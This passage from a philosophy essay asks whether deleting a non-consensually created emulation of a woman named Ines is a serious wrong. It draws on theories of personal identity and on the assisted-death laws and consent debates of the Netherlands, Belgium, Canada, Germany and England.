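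*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a case of this kind. A machine on Earth scans Parfit, and another on Mars builds an exact Replica. Older scanners destroyed the traveler's body, but the new one leaves his intact and damages his heart, and he learns that he will die within a few days. He can talk to the Replica over an intercom. Parfit calls this the Branch-Line Case because his life on Earth has become a short side branch while the main line continues on Mars. In the version in *A Response* (Parfit, 1987), the Replica promises to look after his children and write the book he had planned.

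Most people would take some comfort from this but still think Parfit's prospects were nearly as bad as ordinary death. Parfit thought they were about as good as ordinary survival. He argued that whether the Replica is literally him matters less than whether someone in the future has the right psychological connections to him, such as memories, intentions and character. The Replica has all of these except any formed since the scan. He admitted that this was one of the cases where his view was hardest to believe.

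Parfit supported this view with an example from his own life. Some sleeping pills cause amnesia, so a person who takes one may stay awake for an hour and later remember nothing of the second half. During that half-hour, the person is on a branch that will soon end, because they won't remember it the next day, but nobody thinks that a person dies in the night. Someone who solves a practical problem during that half-hour has to leave a note, and Parfit once found such a note under his razor and had no memory of writing it.

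Ines's case reverses Parfit's, because the duplicate is facing the end and the original will go on. That should make no difference to Parfit, who thinks psychological connections matter whatever causes them. One day after the copying, Ines has nearly everything the copy has, but after ten years she does not. Parfit's view allows for this. He considers a Replica who split off forty years ago and has lived his own life since, and says that having such a Replica is better than ordinary death but "not nearly as good as ordinary survival."

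Parfit's view also implies that people who accept it should care less about their own futures, which a company quoting him would probably not welcome. He points out that if being destroyed and replicated is as good as ordinary survival, ordinary survival is no better than being destroyed and replicated. An executive who is reassured by Parfit about deleting the copy on its first day should be equally untroubled by the prospect of a fatal heart attack the day after being copied.

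The economist Robin Hanson, writing about an imagined society of brain emulations, compares ending a short-lived copy to forgetting. An emulation in that society might split off a copy for a few hours' work and then end it. For a copy that has existed for an afternoon, the loss may be roughly like that of a person who takes a sleeping pill and forgets the evening. But the person who takes the pill is the one who wakes up, whereas Ines, whose mind was copied without her consent, will wake up tomorrow whether or not the company deletes the copy, and she has no memory of its afternoon to lose. The person also chose to take the pill. An emulation that agrees in advance to be the copy that ends has made a similar choice, but Ines agreed to nothing, so the copy inherited no agreement from her. The comparison also gets worse the longer the copy exists, because forgetting ten years would be a catastrophe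 rather than a nuisance.

### Backups and repeated lives

The computer scientist Aaronson (2013) reaches a similar result in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* without relying on any view of personal identity. He applies a general principle against irreversibly destroying knowledge, thoughts or perspectives, "except possibly by their owner." The destruction is worse the more valuable these are, the longer they took to create and the harder they are to replace. By this principle, deleting the last copy of an emulated mind would be murder. If other copies exist, deleting one is at worst like property damage, because it can be restored from a backup.

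Whether anyone can restore Ines's copy depends on what the company has saved. Neither the hospital file nor Ines's memory includes anything the copy has lived through, so neither is a backup of the copy as it is now. By Aaronson's standard, then, deletion gets worse with time. After ten years, it would destroy a decade of memories and ideas that exist nowhere else. If the company had saved the copy's state a moment before ending the instance, deletion would destroy almost nothing, but the copy could then resume, so the company would only have paused it. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, make the same distinction between an off-switch, which preserves an AI system's state, and a kill-switch, which destroys it.

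Aaronson considers it an advantage that his principle does not refer to anyone's first-person experience, since nobody can be sure whether an emulation has any. But if the copy is conscious, as assumed here, the principle leaves out the copy's own loss, which is the greatest. Aaronson says that murder deprives the rest of society of an irreplaceable store of knowledge and experiences, which is true but does not describe the main harm to the victim.

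Aaronson's remark is a version of the claim that a mind matters less if someone can copy and restore it. In 2015, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza called this the objection from duplicability. They replied in part that an artificial mind could be as unique and fragile as a human one, so the objection can't show that artificial minds in general matter less. That doesn't much help Ines's copy on its first evening, when it is about as replaceable as a mind could be. A better answer for the copy is that the scan has made Ines replaceable too. If she were killed that evening, the company could start another instance with all but a day of her memories, but nobody would conclude that killing her was a kind of property damage.

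The physicist Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, asks whether repeating a life adds any value to the world. Suppose programmers can run either one person's life, Alice's, a million times or the lives of a million different people once each. Every life is happy and sealed off from the outside world, and Alice's repeated lives are identical in every thought. Kent describes two intuitions that favor running the different lives. Replication inferiority is the view that repeating Alice's life is worth less than running different lives. Replication futility is the stronger view that the repeats are worth nothing, so a million runs are no better than one. He argues that small glitches, such as a slight, brief change in how a patch of color looks, could hardly change the verdict, so whichever intuition is right should also hold, at least approximately, for nearly identical lives.

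Even if futility is right, deleting one of two nearly identical minds could still be a loss to that mind. Kent is asking whether to create lives, not whether to delete them, and a life that adds nothing to the world's total could still matter greatly to the person living it. His conditions also don't hold for Ines and the copy. Deletion takes away the copy's future, and although the two share a past, their futures were never going to be alike, since only one of them went home from the hospital.

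In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, Parfit says that anyone who equates division with death is confusing two with zero. Kent asks whether two equals one. Two people living side by side have twice as many years between them as one person would, and Parfit mentions this as a reason someone might prefer division to ordinary survival. Yet he concludes that division is only about as good as ordinary survival, and Kent notes that he doesn't explain why the extra years count for so little. If they do count for little, a copy deleted on its first day loses little, because one of the two futures remains. If they count in full, the copy loses a whole life's worth of years even on that day, however closely Ines resembles it.

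### A worked example

A formula makes it easier to see how much depends on this. It is an illustration built for this text, and its numbers are invented:

loss = V × c × (1 − s)

V is the value of the future that deletion takes away. The factor c, which comes from McMahan, measures how closely the copy is tied to that future, from 0 to 1. The factor s, which comes from Parfit, is the share of what matters to the copy that Ines will carry on. Suppose V is 50, which could stand for fifty good years, and c is 0.9. As Ines and the copy diverge, s falls from 0.99 after one day to 0.8 after one year and 0.3 after ten years. V stays the same to keep the example simple.

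| Time since the company started the copy | s | Loss if Ines carries on part of what matters | Loss if they are simply separate people (s = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.99 | 0.45 | 45 |
| One year | 0.8 | 9 | 45 |
| Ten years | 0.3 | 31.5 | 45 |

After one day, the choice between theories of personal identity changes the loss by a factor of a hundred. After ten years it changes the loss by less than half, and the loss is large on either theory. The choice therefore matters most on the first day, when the case for deletion is strongest, and anyone who wants to delete the copy then needs to be very sure of their theory. If someone thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that the copy and Ines are separate people, the expected loss on the first day is about 4.9, roughly eleven times what it would be if that person were certain that Ines carries on nearly everything.

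Parfit would have objected to the formula. He says it is "too crude" to treat a future person with half the usual connections to him as half as good as survival, because it also matters which features that person keeps and whether Parfit values them. He would not mind losing his laziness or his fear of flying. If, after a year, the copy cares most about a friend Ines has never met and work she knows nothing about, a fair value for s would be much lower than the 0.8 that their more than forty years of shared memories might suggest.

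### When the future is bad

Now suppose the copy's future would be miserable and V is −50. The loss becomes negative, so the copy gains from deletion, as Hilda does when the years ahead of her are mostly bad. If Ines and the copy are simply separate people, the gain is 45. With the other values of s, it is 0.45 after one day, 9 after one year and 31.5 after ten.

The figure for the first day can't be right. It implies that sparing the copy fifty years of misery would do it almost no good because Ines is comfortable at home, but her comfort doesn't ease the copy's pain. When V is negative because of suffering, s should be 0, and the gain is 45 from the first day. McMahan gives a reason not to discount the suffering much for weak ties either, at least when it is imminent. He imagines that someone will erase all his memories, beliefs and desires while he remains conscious, and then torture him.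 He thinks it would still be rational to fear the torture.

This correction also raises doubts about the small losses in the table. If Ines's comfort doesn't reduce the copy's pain, her enjoyment probably doesn't replace the copy's pleasure either. Ines can carry on some of what the copy cares about, such as looking after their mother or finishing a project they both remember starting. But if the company deletes the copy, an afternoon in the sun that the copy would have enjoyed is lost, even if Ines enjoys one herself. So s plausibly applies to the copy's aims and not to its experiences. If even a fifth of V consists of experiences that only the copy could have, those alone put the loss at 9 on the first day, twenty times the figure in the table.

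A negative V is also only as reliable as the forecast behind it. If the copy is miserable because the company has isolated it, contact with others might raise V well above zero.

### A small loss and a serious wrong

Even if we accept the figure of 0.45, it doesn't follow that deleting the copy on the first evening would be a minor matter. McMahan describes a man who has one day left to live and will spend it lying in bed. He would lose almost nothing by being killed painlessly, yet McMahan thinks killing him would be seriously wrong because it would fail to respect him as an autonomous person with rights. According to the review of McMahan's book *The Ethics of Killing* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that the wrongness of killing a person is not proportional to the good the person loses. That fits how people think about murder, since killing an eighty-year-old is no lesser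 crime than killing a twenty-year-old. On its first evening the copy can understand what deletion is and refuse it, as the dying man can refuse to be killed. If he is protected although he has almost nothing left to lose, the copy is still protected even though Ines will carry on most of what it cares about.

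## How assisted-death law and ethics treat a request to die

McMahan's dying man has a right to refuse a painless death, but he might instead ask for one. In several countries a doctor could then legally help him, either by administering a lethal drug (euthanasia) or by supplying one for him to take himself (assisted suicide).

People defend assisted death on two grounds. One is self-determination, the idea that a patient should decide when his life ends because it is his. The other is relief of suffering, since death may be the only way to end a misery that medicine can't treat. Either ground alone has awkward implications. Self-determination would allow a doctor to help a healthy thirty-year-old die because he was tired of life, and relief of suffering would allow a doctor to end the life of a suffering patient who had never asked.

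Critics argue that a law requiring both a request and suffering is unstable, because respect for the patient's choice is a reason to drop the suffering requirement, and concern for suffering is a reason to drop the need for a request. But the two requirements can serve different purposes. By asking, the patient waives a right not to be killed. That permission alone doesn't give the doctor a reason to act, but the patient's suffering does.

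### What the laws require

Dutch euthanasia law began with the doctor's duty to relieve suffering. In 1984 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands accepted that this duty could conflict with the duty to preserve life, and a statute in force since 2002 sets out when a doctor may perform euthanasia. Even a patient who meets every condition cannot insist on it, because euthanasia is not a right, as the foreword to *Jaarverslag 2025* notes. That is the annual report of the Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie, the committees that review each death. Belgium's law, also from 2002, is similar, but it requires a second consultation and a month's wait if the patient is not expected to die soon.

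In 2015 Canada's Supreme Court struck down an absolute ban on assisted death as a violation of constitutional rights. Parliament then limited medical assistance in dying (MAID) to people with a "grievous and irremediable" medical condition. Since 2021 they need not be near death. Their suffering must be impossible to relieve under conditions they find acceptable, so a patient can refuse a treatment and still qualify. Mental illness alone does not qualify. That was due to change in March 2027, after three delays, according to Global News' *After 10 years of MAID, key report on mental illness expansion nears*. By August 2026 the federal government had postponed the change indefinitely, as Sanders (2026) reported in *Manitoba supports MAID delay*.

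Germany's Federal Constitutional Court went furthest toward self-determination. In February 2020 it struck down a ban on organized assisted suicide and held that the constitution protects a right to a self-determined death, including the freedom to seek help from anyone willing to give it. The right doesn't depend on illness, and nobody has to justify using it. But the decision must be free. The person must be able to form a will undistorted by an acute mental disorder, know the alternatives, be under no undue pressure, and have a lasting and firm wish to die. The state may impose counseling and waiting periods, and no doctor has to take part. Euthanasia is still a crime. In 2023 the German parliament rejected two bills that would have set a procedure for exercising the right.

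In England and Wales, helping someone to die by suicide is still a crime with a maximum sentence of fourteen years. A bill to change this passed the House of Commons in 2025 but ran out of time in the House of Lords after a group of peers tabled hundreds of amendments (Macdonald, 2026, *Why assisted dying bill is returning to Parliament*). On September 11, 2026, the Commons voted down an almost identical bill by 286 to 270 (Pylas, 2026, *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying*). The bill would have covered adults with less than six months to live, whether or not they were suffering. Zubir Ahmed, a surgeon and member of Parliament, opposed that test, saying he was wrong as often as right when asked whether a patient had six months left.

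All five positions require a voluntary choice, adequate information and the capacity to decide, although some laws accept an earlier written request in place of current capacity for people with advanced dementia. The positions differ more on their other requirements.

| | Illness or suffering | Lasting wish | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Unbearable suffering with a medical basis and no prospect of improvement | Well-considered request, no fixed waiting period | Doctor and patient must conclude that no reasonable one is left |
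| Belgium | Constant, unbearable suffering from a serious, incurable condition | Repeated request; one month's wait if death is not near | Doctor and patient must conclude that no reasonable one is left |
| Canada | Serious, incurable condition, advanced decline and intolerable suffering | At least 90 days of assessment if death is not reasonably foreseeable | If death is not reasonably foreseeable, the patient must seriously consider them but may decline |
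| Germany (2020 ruling) | None required | Lasting and firm | The person must know of them |
| England and Wales (rejected bill) | Terminal illness, under six months to live | "Clear, settled and informed wish"; 14 days' reflection | Doctors would have had to explain them |

Under the approval process in the English bill, two doctors would have assessed the patient at least seven days apart, and a panel would then have considered the case (Nugent, 2026, *UK End of Life Bill*). Dutch and Belgian committees examine a case only after the patient has died.

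### How doctors test a request

A Dutch doctor must consult an independent colleague, who sees the patient and gives a written opinion. The Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie (regional euthanasia review committees) want the colleague to speak with the patient in private for at least part of the visit. Marie-José Burger, an ethicist on one of the committees, explains that even eye contact with a relative or the patient's own doctor can stop a patient from speaking freely. The patient may think that dying is best for everyone, or may not want to go back on an earlier choice. In a 2025 case, the committees ruled against a doctor who had sat in on the consultation.

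The annual report also describes a man in his forties who had suffered from severe depression for more than twenty years. He first raised euthanasia with his family doctor about seven years before he died, and he repeated the request dozens of times. He had tried several kinds of psychotherapy, medication, hospital admissions and electroconvulsive therapy, which caused him to lose much of his memory. An independent psychiatrist found him capable of deciding but noted that a few treatments were still untried. The first consultant wasn't satisfied that his suffering was beyond help. The family doctor then obtained a letter from the man's own psychiatrist and consulted a second psychiatrist, who discussed the remaining treatments with him at length and concluded that they were no longer reasonable alternatives for him. The law did not require him to try every treatment, and the review committee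 agreed with the second psychiatrist's conclusion.

Official figures cover deaths much better than requests that did not lead to a death. The Dutch committees received 10,341 reports of euthanasia in 2025, which made up 5.97% of all deaths. In 174 of these cases, the suffering came wholly or largely from psychiatric conditions. The committees found that doctors had broken the rules in seven of the cases they judged that year, including five that concerned how the doctor carried out the procedure. The committees have no count of refusals, which they think may outnumber the deaths.

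Expertisecentrum Euthanasie takes on requests to die that a patient's own doctor finds too complex or is unwilling to handle. Its *2025 in beeld* reports that the center received 5,000 requests in 2025 and granted 1,477. For psychiatric suffering, it received 881 and granted 125, though not all of the 125 were among the 881, because such cases often run from one year into the next. Staff also telephoned 352 young applicants with psychiatric suffering, and 95 of them withdrew after the call. A nurse who makes these calls says that most applicants are grateful for the chance to tell their story. Many of the 95 had just learned that they didn't meet the center's criteria, so their withdrawals don't show that all of them had stopped wanting to die.

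Belgium recorded 4,486 euthanasia cases in 2025, about 4% of deaths, according to the Federal Commission for the Control and Evaluation of Euthanasia. Of these patients, 1,117 were not expected to die soon, and 74 had psychiatric conditions. In 138 cases, the commission asked doctors to clarify the procedure or their compliance with the law, and it eventually approved all 138. Its figures exclude requests that patients withdrew or doctors refused. Germany has no official count of assisted suicides.

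Canada publishes the fullest record. *Medical assistance in dying has been legal for 10 years in Canada* (Ireland, 2026) notes that the latest national data in June 2026 were for 2024. Health Canada's *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* (2025) lists 22,535 requests resolved in 2024. In 16,499 cases the person received an assisted death, and in 4,017 the person died of another cause first. Assessors found 1,327 people ineligible, and 692 withdrew. Among the 20,399 requests from people whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable, about 3% were found ineligible and 2% were withdrawn. For the 1,233 requests from people who were not near death, the shares were about 26% and 9%. Those people have far more to lose from a mistaken approval, so it is reassuring that assessors turn away a larger share of them, but we can't tell from these figures whether they turned away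 the right ones.

Low rates of reported violations are also hard to interpret. Doctors may be careful, or reviewers may seldom find problems because the doctors involved largely wrote the file and the patient can no longer dispute it.

### The case for a right to choose death

The best-known defense of such a right is *Assisted Suicide: The Philosophers' Brief* (1997), by Ronald Dworkin, Thomas Nagel, Robert Nozick, John Rawls, Thomas Scanlon and Judith Jarvis Thomson. They submitted it to the US Supreme Court after terminally ill patients and their doctors challenged bans on assisted suicide in Washington State and New York.

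The philosophers began from the principle that people are entitled to make the most personal decisions about the value of their own lives, according to their own religious or philosophical convictions. How to die is one of those decisions. Some people want to hold on to the end, and others think months of sedation would spoil the life that came before. A government that forces everyone to die in the way one group approves of takes a side on a question it should leave to each person.

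They then compared assisted suicide with switching off a ventilator at a competent patient's request, which American law already allowed even if both doctor and patient intended the patient to die. The philosophers saw no moral difference between this and prescribing a lethal drug to a patient who asks for one. They thought the important distinction was between acting with the patient's consent and acting without it. A doctor who switches off the ventilator of a patient who wants to live commits a terrible wrong, even though the doctor has only stopped a treatment.

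The brief accepted limits on the right to help with dying. A state may prevent the deaths of people who would plausibly be grateful later, and may demand evidence that a decision is informed, stable and free. But it argued that the risk of mistakes justifies procedures, not a complete ban, because a ban also leads to mistakes by forcing some people to go through a death they have good reason to avoid.

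The court unanimously rejected the claim in June 1997. It held that the right to refuse treatment comes from a long tradition of protecting people against unwanted interference with their bodies, and that this tradition doesn't extend to help with dying. The difference is real, because a patient on an unwanted ventilator is asking others to leave her alone, while a patient who wants a lethal prescription needs someone's help. This explains why the first patient has a stronger claim on her doctor, but it doesn't obviously explain why the state should stop a willing doctor from helping the second.

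### Velleman's objection

In *Against the Right to Die*, the philosopher J. David Velleman (1992) objected that having an option can harm people even if they would never choose badly and could always decline it. He drew part of his argument from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied bargaining. A night cashier who can't open the safe is better off than one who can, because there is no point in threatening him.

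Velleman's example of a dinner invitation is closer to the case of dying. Once invited, a person can no longer stay at home without deciding to. They have to decline, and the host may wonder why. Most people likewise go on living without having chosen to, but once a sick or disabled person has a recognized option to die, going on living becomes a choice that others can ask them to justify. If their relatives are exhausted and short of money, the person may have no answer that satisfies everyone. They may then reasonably prefer to die, although they would have been better off if the subject had never come up.

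This is a stronger objection than the usual worry about coercion, because it applies even when nobody threatens or deceives the patient. The patient may be capable, well informed and correct that dying is now the best choice available, so a doctor who tests for capacity and pressure would find nothing wrong. Velleman was arguing against making help in dying an established right, and he did not conclude that such help is always wrong.

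One reply to Velleman is that many patients already have such an option. Someone who depends on a ventilator or dialysis can refuse it and die, and may face the same unspoken question from relatives, but few people want to abolish the right to refuse treatment. Velleman's defenders can answer that this right is worth keeping despite that burden because the alternative is forcing treatment on people. His objection then has to be weighed against other considerations, and the balance might differ from place to place.

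An option can also help people who never use it. Nugent, who supported the English bill, writes that his wife prepared to end her life while she was dying of cancer. He says her quality of life improved greatly once the plans were in place, and she eventually died naturally. Velleman's argument doesn't rule this out, but a law that removes the option for patients who feel like a burden also removes it for people like Nugent's wife.

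A third response is to allow requests but restrict offers. When the Australian state of Victoria legalized assisted dying in 2017, it barred health workers from raising the subject with patients. This partly meets the objection, because health workers don't suggest assisted death to patients. But the ban can't return patients to a situation without the option, and it leaves out those who don't know they can ask.

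### Requests that follow a wrong

Shanti De Corte was 17 and about to leave on a school trip when terrorists bombed Brussels Airport in March 2016. She was close to the explosions but was not physically injured. Afterwards she had severe depression and post-traumatic stress, and she received psychiatric treatment in Antwerp. Her school's psychologist later said she was already vulnerable before the attack. Two psychiatrists approved her request for euthanasia, and she died in May 2022, at 23. A neurologist in Brussels complained that her doctors had not tried every treatment, and prosecutors in Antwerp looked into the case. A member of the euthanasia commission said the commission had found no problem with the file.

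The disagreement was about whether anyone could still have helped her. Belgian law requires the suffering to be unbearable and incurable, regardless of whether a bomb or a virus caused it. In the public accounts of her case, neither her doctors nor her family presented her death as putting the bombing right, and it is hard to see how they could have. Most people who heard of her death saw it as further harm done to her by the bombers. Those who thought the doctors were right to agree to it did so because it ended her suffering.

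Frank Van Den Bleeken's case raised a harder question about the state's role in a request to die. He had committed a rape and murder in the 1980s, and Belgium had confined him as mentally ill for almost thirty years. He said he was a danger to others and was not being treated for it, and he asked to go to a specialist clinic in the Netherlands. When the authorities refused, he asked to die. In 2014 they agreed to let him leave prison for euthanasia. By then the European Court of Human Rights had repeatedly ruled against Belgium for keeping mentally ill offenders in prisons without proper treatment. Critics said the state was letting him die instead of giving him the care it owed him. In January 2015, days before the planned date, his doctors withdrew, and the government announced it would move him to a psychiatric facility in Ghent.

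In Canada, similar disputes have arisen over housing and home care. In February 2022 a 51-year-old Toronto woman, whom CTV News called Sophia, received an assisted death. She had a condition that caused severe reactions to tobacco smoke and cleaning products, and she and her supporters had spent two years looking for affordable housing free of them. Doctors had written to officials on her behalf. Sathya Dhara Kovac, who had the degenerative disease ALS, received an assisted death in Winnipeg that October after trying to get more help at home. In an obituary she wrote for herself, she said that "a system", not a genetic disease, had killed her. She was accusing the authorities, and nothing in the obituary suggests she thought that providing an assisted death made up for the help she hadn't received.

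Amir Farsoud of St. Catharines, Ontario, who had severe back pain, applied for an assisted death that same autumn because he expected to lose his home. He said he didn't want to die but feared homelessness more. After reporters told his story, strangers gave him more than $60,000, and he no longer wanted an assisted death. Money could not have changed De Corte's mind. Farsoud's case suggests that a request can be sincere, considered and consistent and still depend on something other people could easily change.

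It is uncertain how common such cases are. Health Canada reports that 2.5% of the people who received an assisted death in 2024 needed palliative care and did not get it, although most of them had access to it. Its comparison of neighborhoods found no sign that recipients came disproportionately from poorer ones, but it warns that neighborhood data don't describe individual recipients. Ontario's chief coroner has found that recipients who were not near death were more likely than the others to live in deprived areas. In Quebec, 7.9% of deaths in 2024–25 were medically assisted. *How Quebec has influenced medical assistance in dying across Canada* (Desautels, 2026) says it is unclear whether the increase in assisted deaths there reflects broad acceptance or poor access to care.

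Philosophers disagree about what a doctor should do when society has failed the person asking to die. *Choosing Death in Unjust Conditions*, by Kayla Wiebe and Amy Mullin (2023), argues that unjust circumstances don't by themselves make someone incapable of an autonomous choice. If help is not coming, they argue, refusing the request leaves the person with both the injustice and the suffering. They defend granting it as harm reduction, the least bad of several tragic options. Opponents answer that a government has less reason to provide housing or care if the people who need them can die instead. In 2025 the United Nations committee on disability rights urged Canada to stop providing assisted death to people who are not near the end of life.

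Both sides can be partly right. A doctor with one suffering patient can't build housing, and may do the most good by agreeing to the patient's request to die. Officials who could provide the housing can't cite that request as a reason not to. Wiebe and Mullin's argument depends on help being unavailable, so it is a poor excuse for those who are withholding it.

An organization can provoke anger by offering death to someone it owed something else. In 2022 a Canadian veteran was seeking help for post-traumatic stress and a brain injury when an employee of the veterans department brought up assisted dying unprompted. People close to him said he felt betrayed. The department apologized, and its investigation later concluded that the same employee had raised the subject inappropriately with four veterans. The minister referred the matter to the police. The veteran could refuse, and the department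 had no power to approve an assisted death. The offer still hurt him, much as one would expect from Velleman's argument, because it came from people whose job was to help him live.

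## When the copy asks to be deleted

Suppose Ines's copy asks to be deleted after a year on the company's computers. The company could delete the copy in a second, and doing so would save electricity and remove an inconvenient witness. Before anyone acts on the request, it should pass at least the tests that a patient's request would have to pass.

*Assisted death in eating disorders*, a review of cases, defines a voluntary request as one the patient makes deliberately, from authentic desires, with enough understanding, and free from anyone else's control. A copy can ask deliberately as easily as anyone, but whether it meets the other three conditions depends heavily on the company.

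### Competence and information

If the scan was good, the copy can reason as well as Ines could on the morning of her operation. A company that claimed otherwise would have to explain why it spent a year questioning the copy and relying on its answers. But the timing of the request also matters. On the first evening, the copy has just learned that it isn't going home. Few doctors would act on a request to die from a patient who had learned that afternoon that she was paralyzed, however clearly she argued for it.

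Suppose a badly tuned model leaves the copy in a constant despair that Ines has never felt, and engineers could correct it in an afternoon. The copy should hear about the repair before anyone considers deleting it. But the repair would alter its mind, and the copy may refuse it, as a Canadian patient may refuse a treatment and still qualify for an assisted death. If the fault distorts the copy's reasoning as well as its mood, it may not be competent to refuse, and somebody independent would have to decide whether to repair it before considering deletion.

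The copy may want everything to end, so it also needs to know that the company could start another instance from the hospital file after deleting it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that digital people might need a right to leave certain conditions permanently, with a ban on reloading copies that objected to it. Without such a rule, nobody can honestly promise the copy that no other instance will be started.

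The copy learns about the outside world only through the company's machines. The company could tell it that Ines had died, or that no other host would take it, and the copy would have no way to check. In Bradley and Saad's story, Emma's makers repeatedly fool her into thinking she has escaped into the real world. Bradley and Saad conclude that informed consent seems unattainable for someone deceived on that scale. A hospital patient can phone a relative, but Ines's copy would need a line to the outside that the company doesn't run, and someone at the other end to check what the company has told it.

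### Pressure and editing

The Dutch rule that a second doctor should see the patient in private guards against pressure from relatives. It would not help much if the company had altered the copy's desires. Emma's makers repeatedly cause her stress, anxiety or fear when she has thoughts they don't want her to have, until she stops having them, and they shape her so that her values feel authentic to her. She could see a doctor in private and still sincerely say what her makers wanted.

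Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that informed consent is not a reliable safeguard when somebody has engineered it. One of their proposals is to let earlier saved states of a mind judge later changes to it. For Ines's copy, the earliest saved state is the hospital file, so consulting it would mean starting another mind without permission. It would be better for independent engineers to compare stored states without running them and to check the company's records. They could also use Ines as a rough comparison, since she began the year with the same character. Her wish to live is weak evidence that the copy was edited, because she spent the year at home and did not share its experiences. But if the copy no longer cares about anything they both loved, and its experiences don't explain why, the engineers should look for an edit.

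If the company edits the copy after it asks to be deleted, someone has to ask it again whether it wants that. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), a study of rules that AI agents wrote in 40 sessions, notes that human consent law assumes the person who agrees will still exist after the act. Rewriting a mind, or rolling it back to an earlier state, may leave a different mind. Some of the agents' rules required consent to such changes, but none addressed whether that consent still counted afterwards.

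Suppose the engineers find no edits, and the copy wants to die because it has spent a year alone. APA's *consent and the formation of preferences* (2026) suggests that consent loses some of its force when strong social pressure arising from injustice formed the preference behind it. That applies to a copy whose keepers have spent months convincing it that copies are worthless, but not to one that has always hated being alone, because isolation hasn't changed what that copy wants and has only made deletion its quickest escape.

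Philosophers writing about Canada disagree over what to make of such a choice. Wiebe and Mullin (2023), in *Decision-making in injustice*, object that calling such a person incapable treats the decision as the problem, rather than the injustice behind it. Ishikura (2026), in *Hoping for MAiD*, agrees that patients like Sathya Dhara Kovac can choose autonomously, though she takes no position on whether they should be allowed an assisted death for mainly social reasons. Pullman (2023), in *Moral and Intellectual Gymnastics in Defense of Canada's Out-of-Control MAiD Regime*, objects by describing a parent and child taken hostage. If the parent kills either the child or themselves, the criminal will free the survivor; otherwise the criminal will kill both. The parent chooses to die, and Pullman rejects any reasoning that treats this as simply an autonomous choice.

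It matters here that a person narrowed the parent's options. *Exploitation in International Paid Surrogacy Arrangements* compares a cancer patient whose only hope is a nasty treatment with someone who must give a kidney to an assailant's sister or be killed. Both have only one tolerable option, but nobody thinks the cancer patient's consent is invalid.

Both sides can be right about the copy if, as Enoch (2024) argues in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, consent is always to one thing rather than another. In his example, a man under threat of a beating hires a bodyguard. The bodyguard has earned his fee, because the man preferred paying to going unprotected. But if the man sues his attacker for the fee, the attacker can't reply that the man agreed to pay it. The man never agreed to pay rather than be left alone, and the attacker owed it to him to leave him alone. If the bodyguard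 was working with the attacker, he has no right to the fee.

Ines's copy may likewise prefer deletion to another year of isolation. But it hasn't said it prefers deletion to what the company owes it, a decent life on someone else's computers. So the company can't rely on the request, although an outsider with no power to free the copy perhaps could. Gerver (2021), in *Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, reaches a similar result by asking whether the options include everything the person receiving the consent has a duty to offer. Millum (2013), in *Consent Under Pressure*, is stricter, because he thinks a serious, illegitimate threat invalidates consent no matter who receives it. But he would let a tattoo artist tattoo an unwilling customer if that were the only way to save her from a beating and she confirmed that she preferred the tattoo. On all three views, the company must offer release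 before it can rely on the request.

### A steady wish and real alternatives

Anyone testing whether the copy's wish to be deleted is lasting has to measure time as the copy experiences it. Canada requires at least ninety days to assess patients for assisted dying if they are not near death, but a copy might not experience ninety days as a human would. If the company ran it a thousand times faster than a human brain, it would live through nearly 250 years in that time. At a thousandth of human speed, it would live through little more than two hours.

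Repeated requests can also mislead. The Dutch patient with severe depression had years of treatment and thought between his first request to die and his last. A copy may have had no such time to reconsider, because it can be reset to an earlier state, as Emma's makers often do with her. If the company restarted Ines's copy fifty times from the same bad morning, it could collect fifty requests that were evidence only of what the copy wanted that morning.

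The alternatives offered to the copy have to be real, and they could be unusually good. It could move to an independent host with its own money and a lawyer, have company and something to do, and live in surroundings it chose. *Beneficence-Based Obligations and Ethics Consultation in Assisted Dying* suggests that someone asked to help a person die can base the decision partly on whether that person has a better alternative. A patient with ALS may have none, but much of the copy's misery comes from software, staffing and company policy, which can be changed. Amir Farsoud stopped wanting an assisted death when strangers gave him money, and it would be reckless to delete the copy before trying comparable help.

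Still, the alternatives might not be enough. The copy may want its old life, but Ines is living it. No host can give it back its home or its place in the family, and it may find a comfortable life among strangers unbearable. If it has tried release, or understands the offer and keeps refusing it, its request deserves about as much weight as a human patient's.

### Where the comparison fails

Deletion needs no needle and can't be painful if nobody experiences it. It would also avoid most of the procedural mistakes that Dutch reviewers still find in euthanasia cases. But a doctor who has to prepare, travel and look at the patient has more chances to notice that something is wrong than a technician who can end a life with one command.

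The copy probably has no illness, which would disqualify it under all the rules compared earlier except Germany's. *Critical Medical Ethics as an Approach to the Debate About Assisted Suicide* calls Germany's rule unusual because it relies only on the individual's will. *An autonomy-based approach to assisted suicide* explains that elsewhere, supporters of legalization usually take severe suffering from an irremediable condition as the sign that death is in the person's interests. Illness is a poor sign of this for a copy, because its suffering could be hopeless without any disease, and a doctor would have no earlier patients from whom to learn how such suffering usually progresses.

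In another respect the copy's claim is stronger than a healthy person's. It runs only because the company keeps a machine on, so its request to stop is much like a patient's request to have a ventilator switched off. That argument alone justifies only pausing the copy. To justify destroying its saved state as well, the copy has to add that it doesn't want anyone to be able to restart it, which is reasonable after what happened to Ines.

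The largest difference is that the company made the copy, controls its conditions, stands to gain from its death and would carry out the deletion itself. The Belgian state had failed to treat Frank Van Den Bleeken before agreeing to let him die, but it had not brought him into existence, and his doctors were free to withdraw.

### Emma and the merciful deletion

The company might say that deleting a miserable copy is kind. Bradley and Saad thought this the most promising defense for Emma's makers, who subjected her to erased memories, betrayal and bereavement, and deleted many versions of her. But the two philosophers point out that it can't be part of a defense against all the charges, because the makers would have to admit most of the other mistreatment to excuse the killing. Self-defense is no better an excuse, since the makers knowingly created whatever danger Emma poses.

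The arithmetic of the earlier example, without its discounts, shows what is wrong with the plea. If the copy's future under present conditions is worth −50, deletion, worth 0, is a gain of 50. But if a decent host would make that future worth +50, deletion leaves the copy 50 worse off than release would. The company can make deletion look as favorable as it likes compared with present conditions by treating the copy worse.

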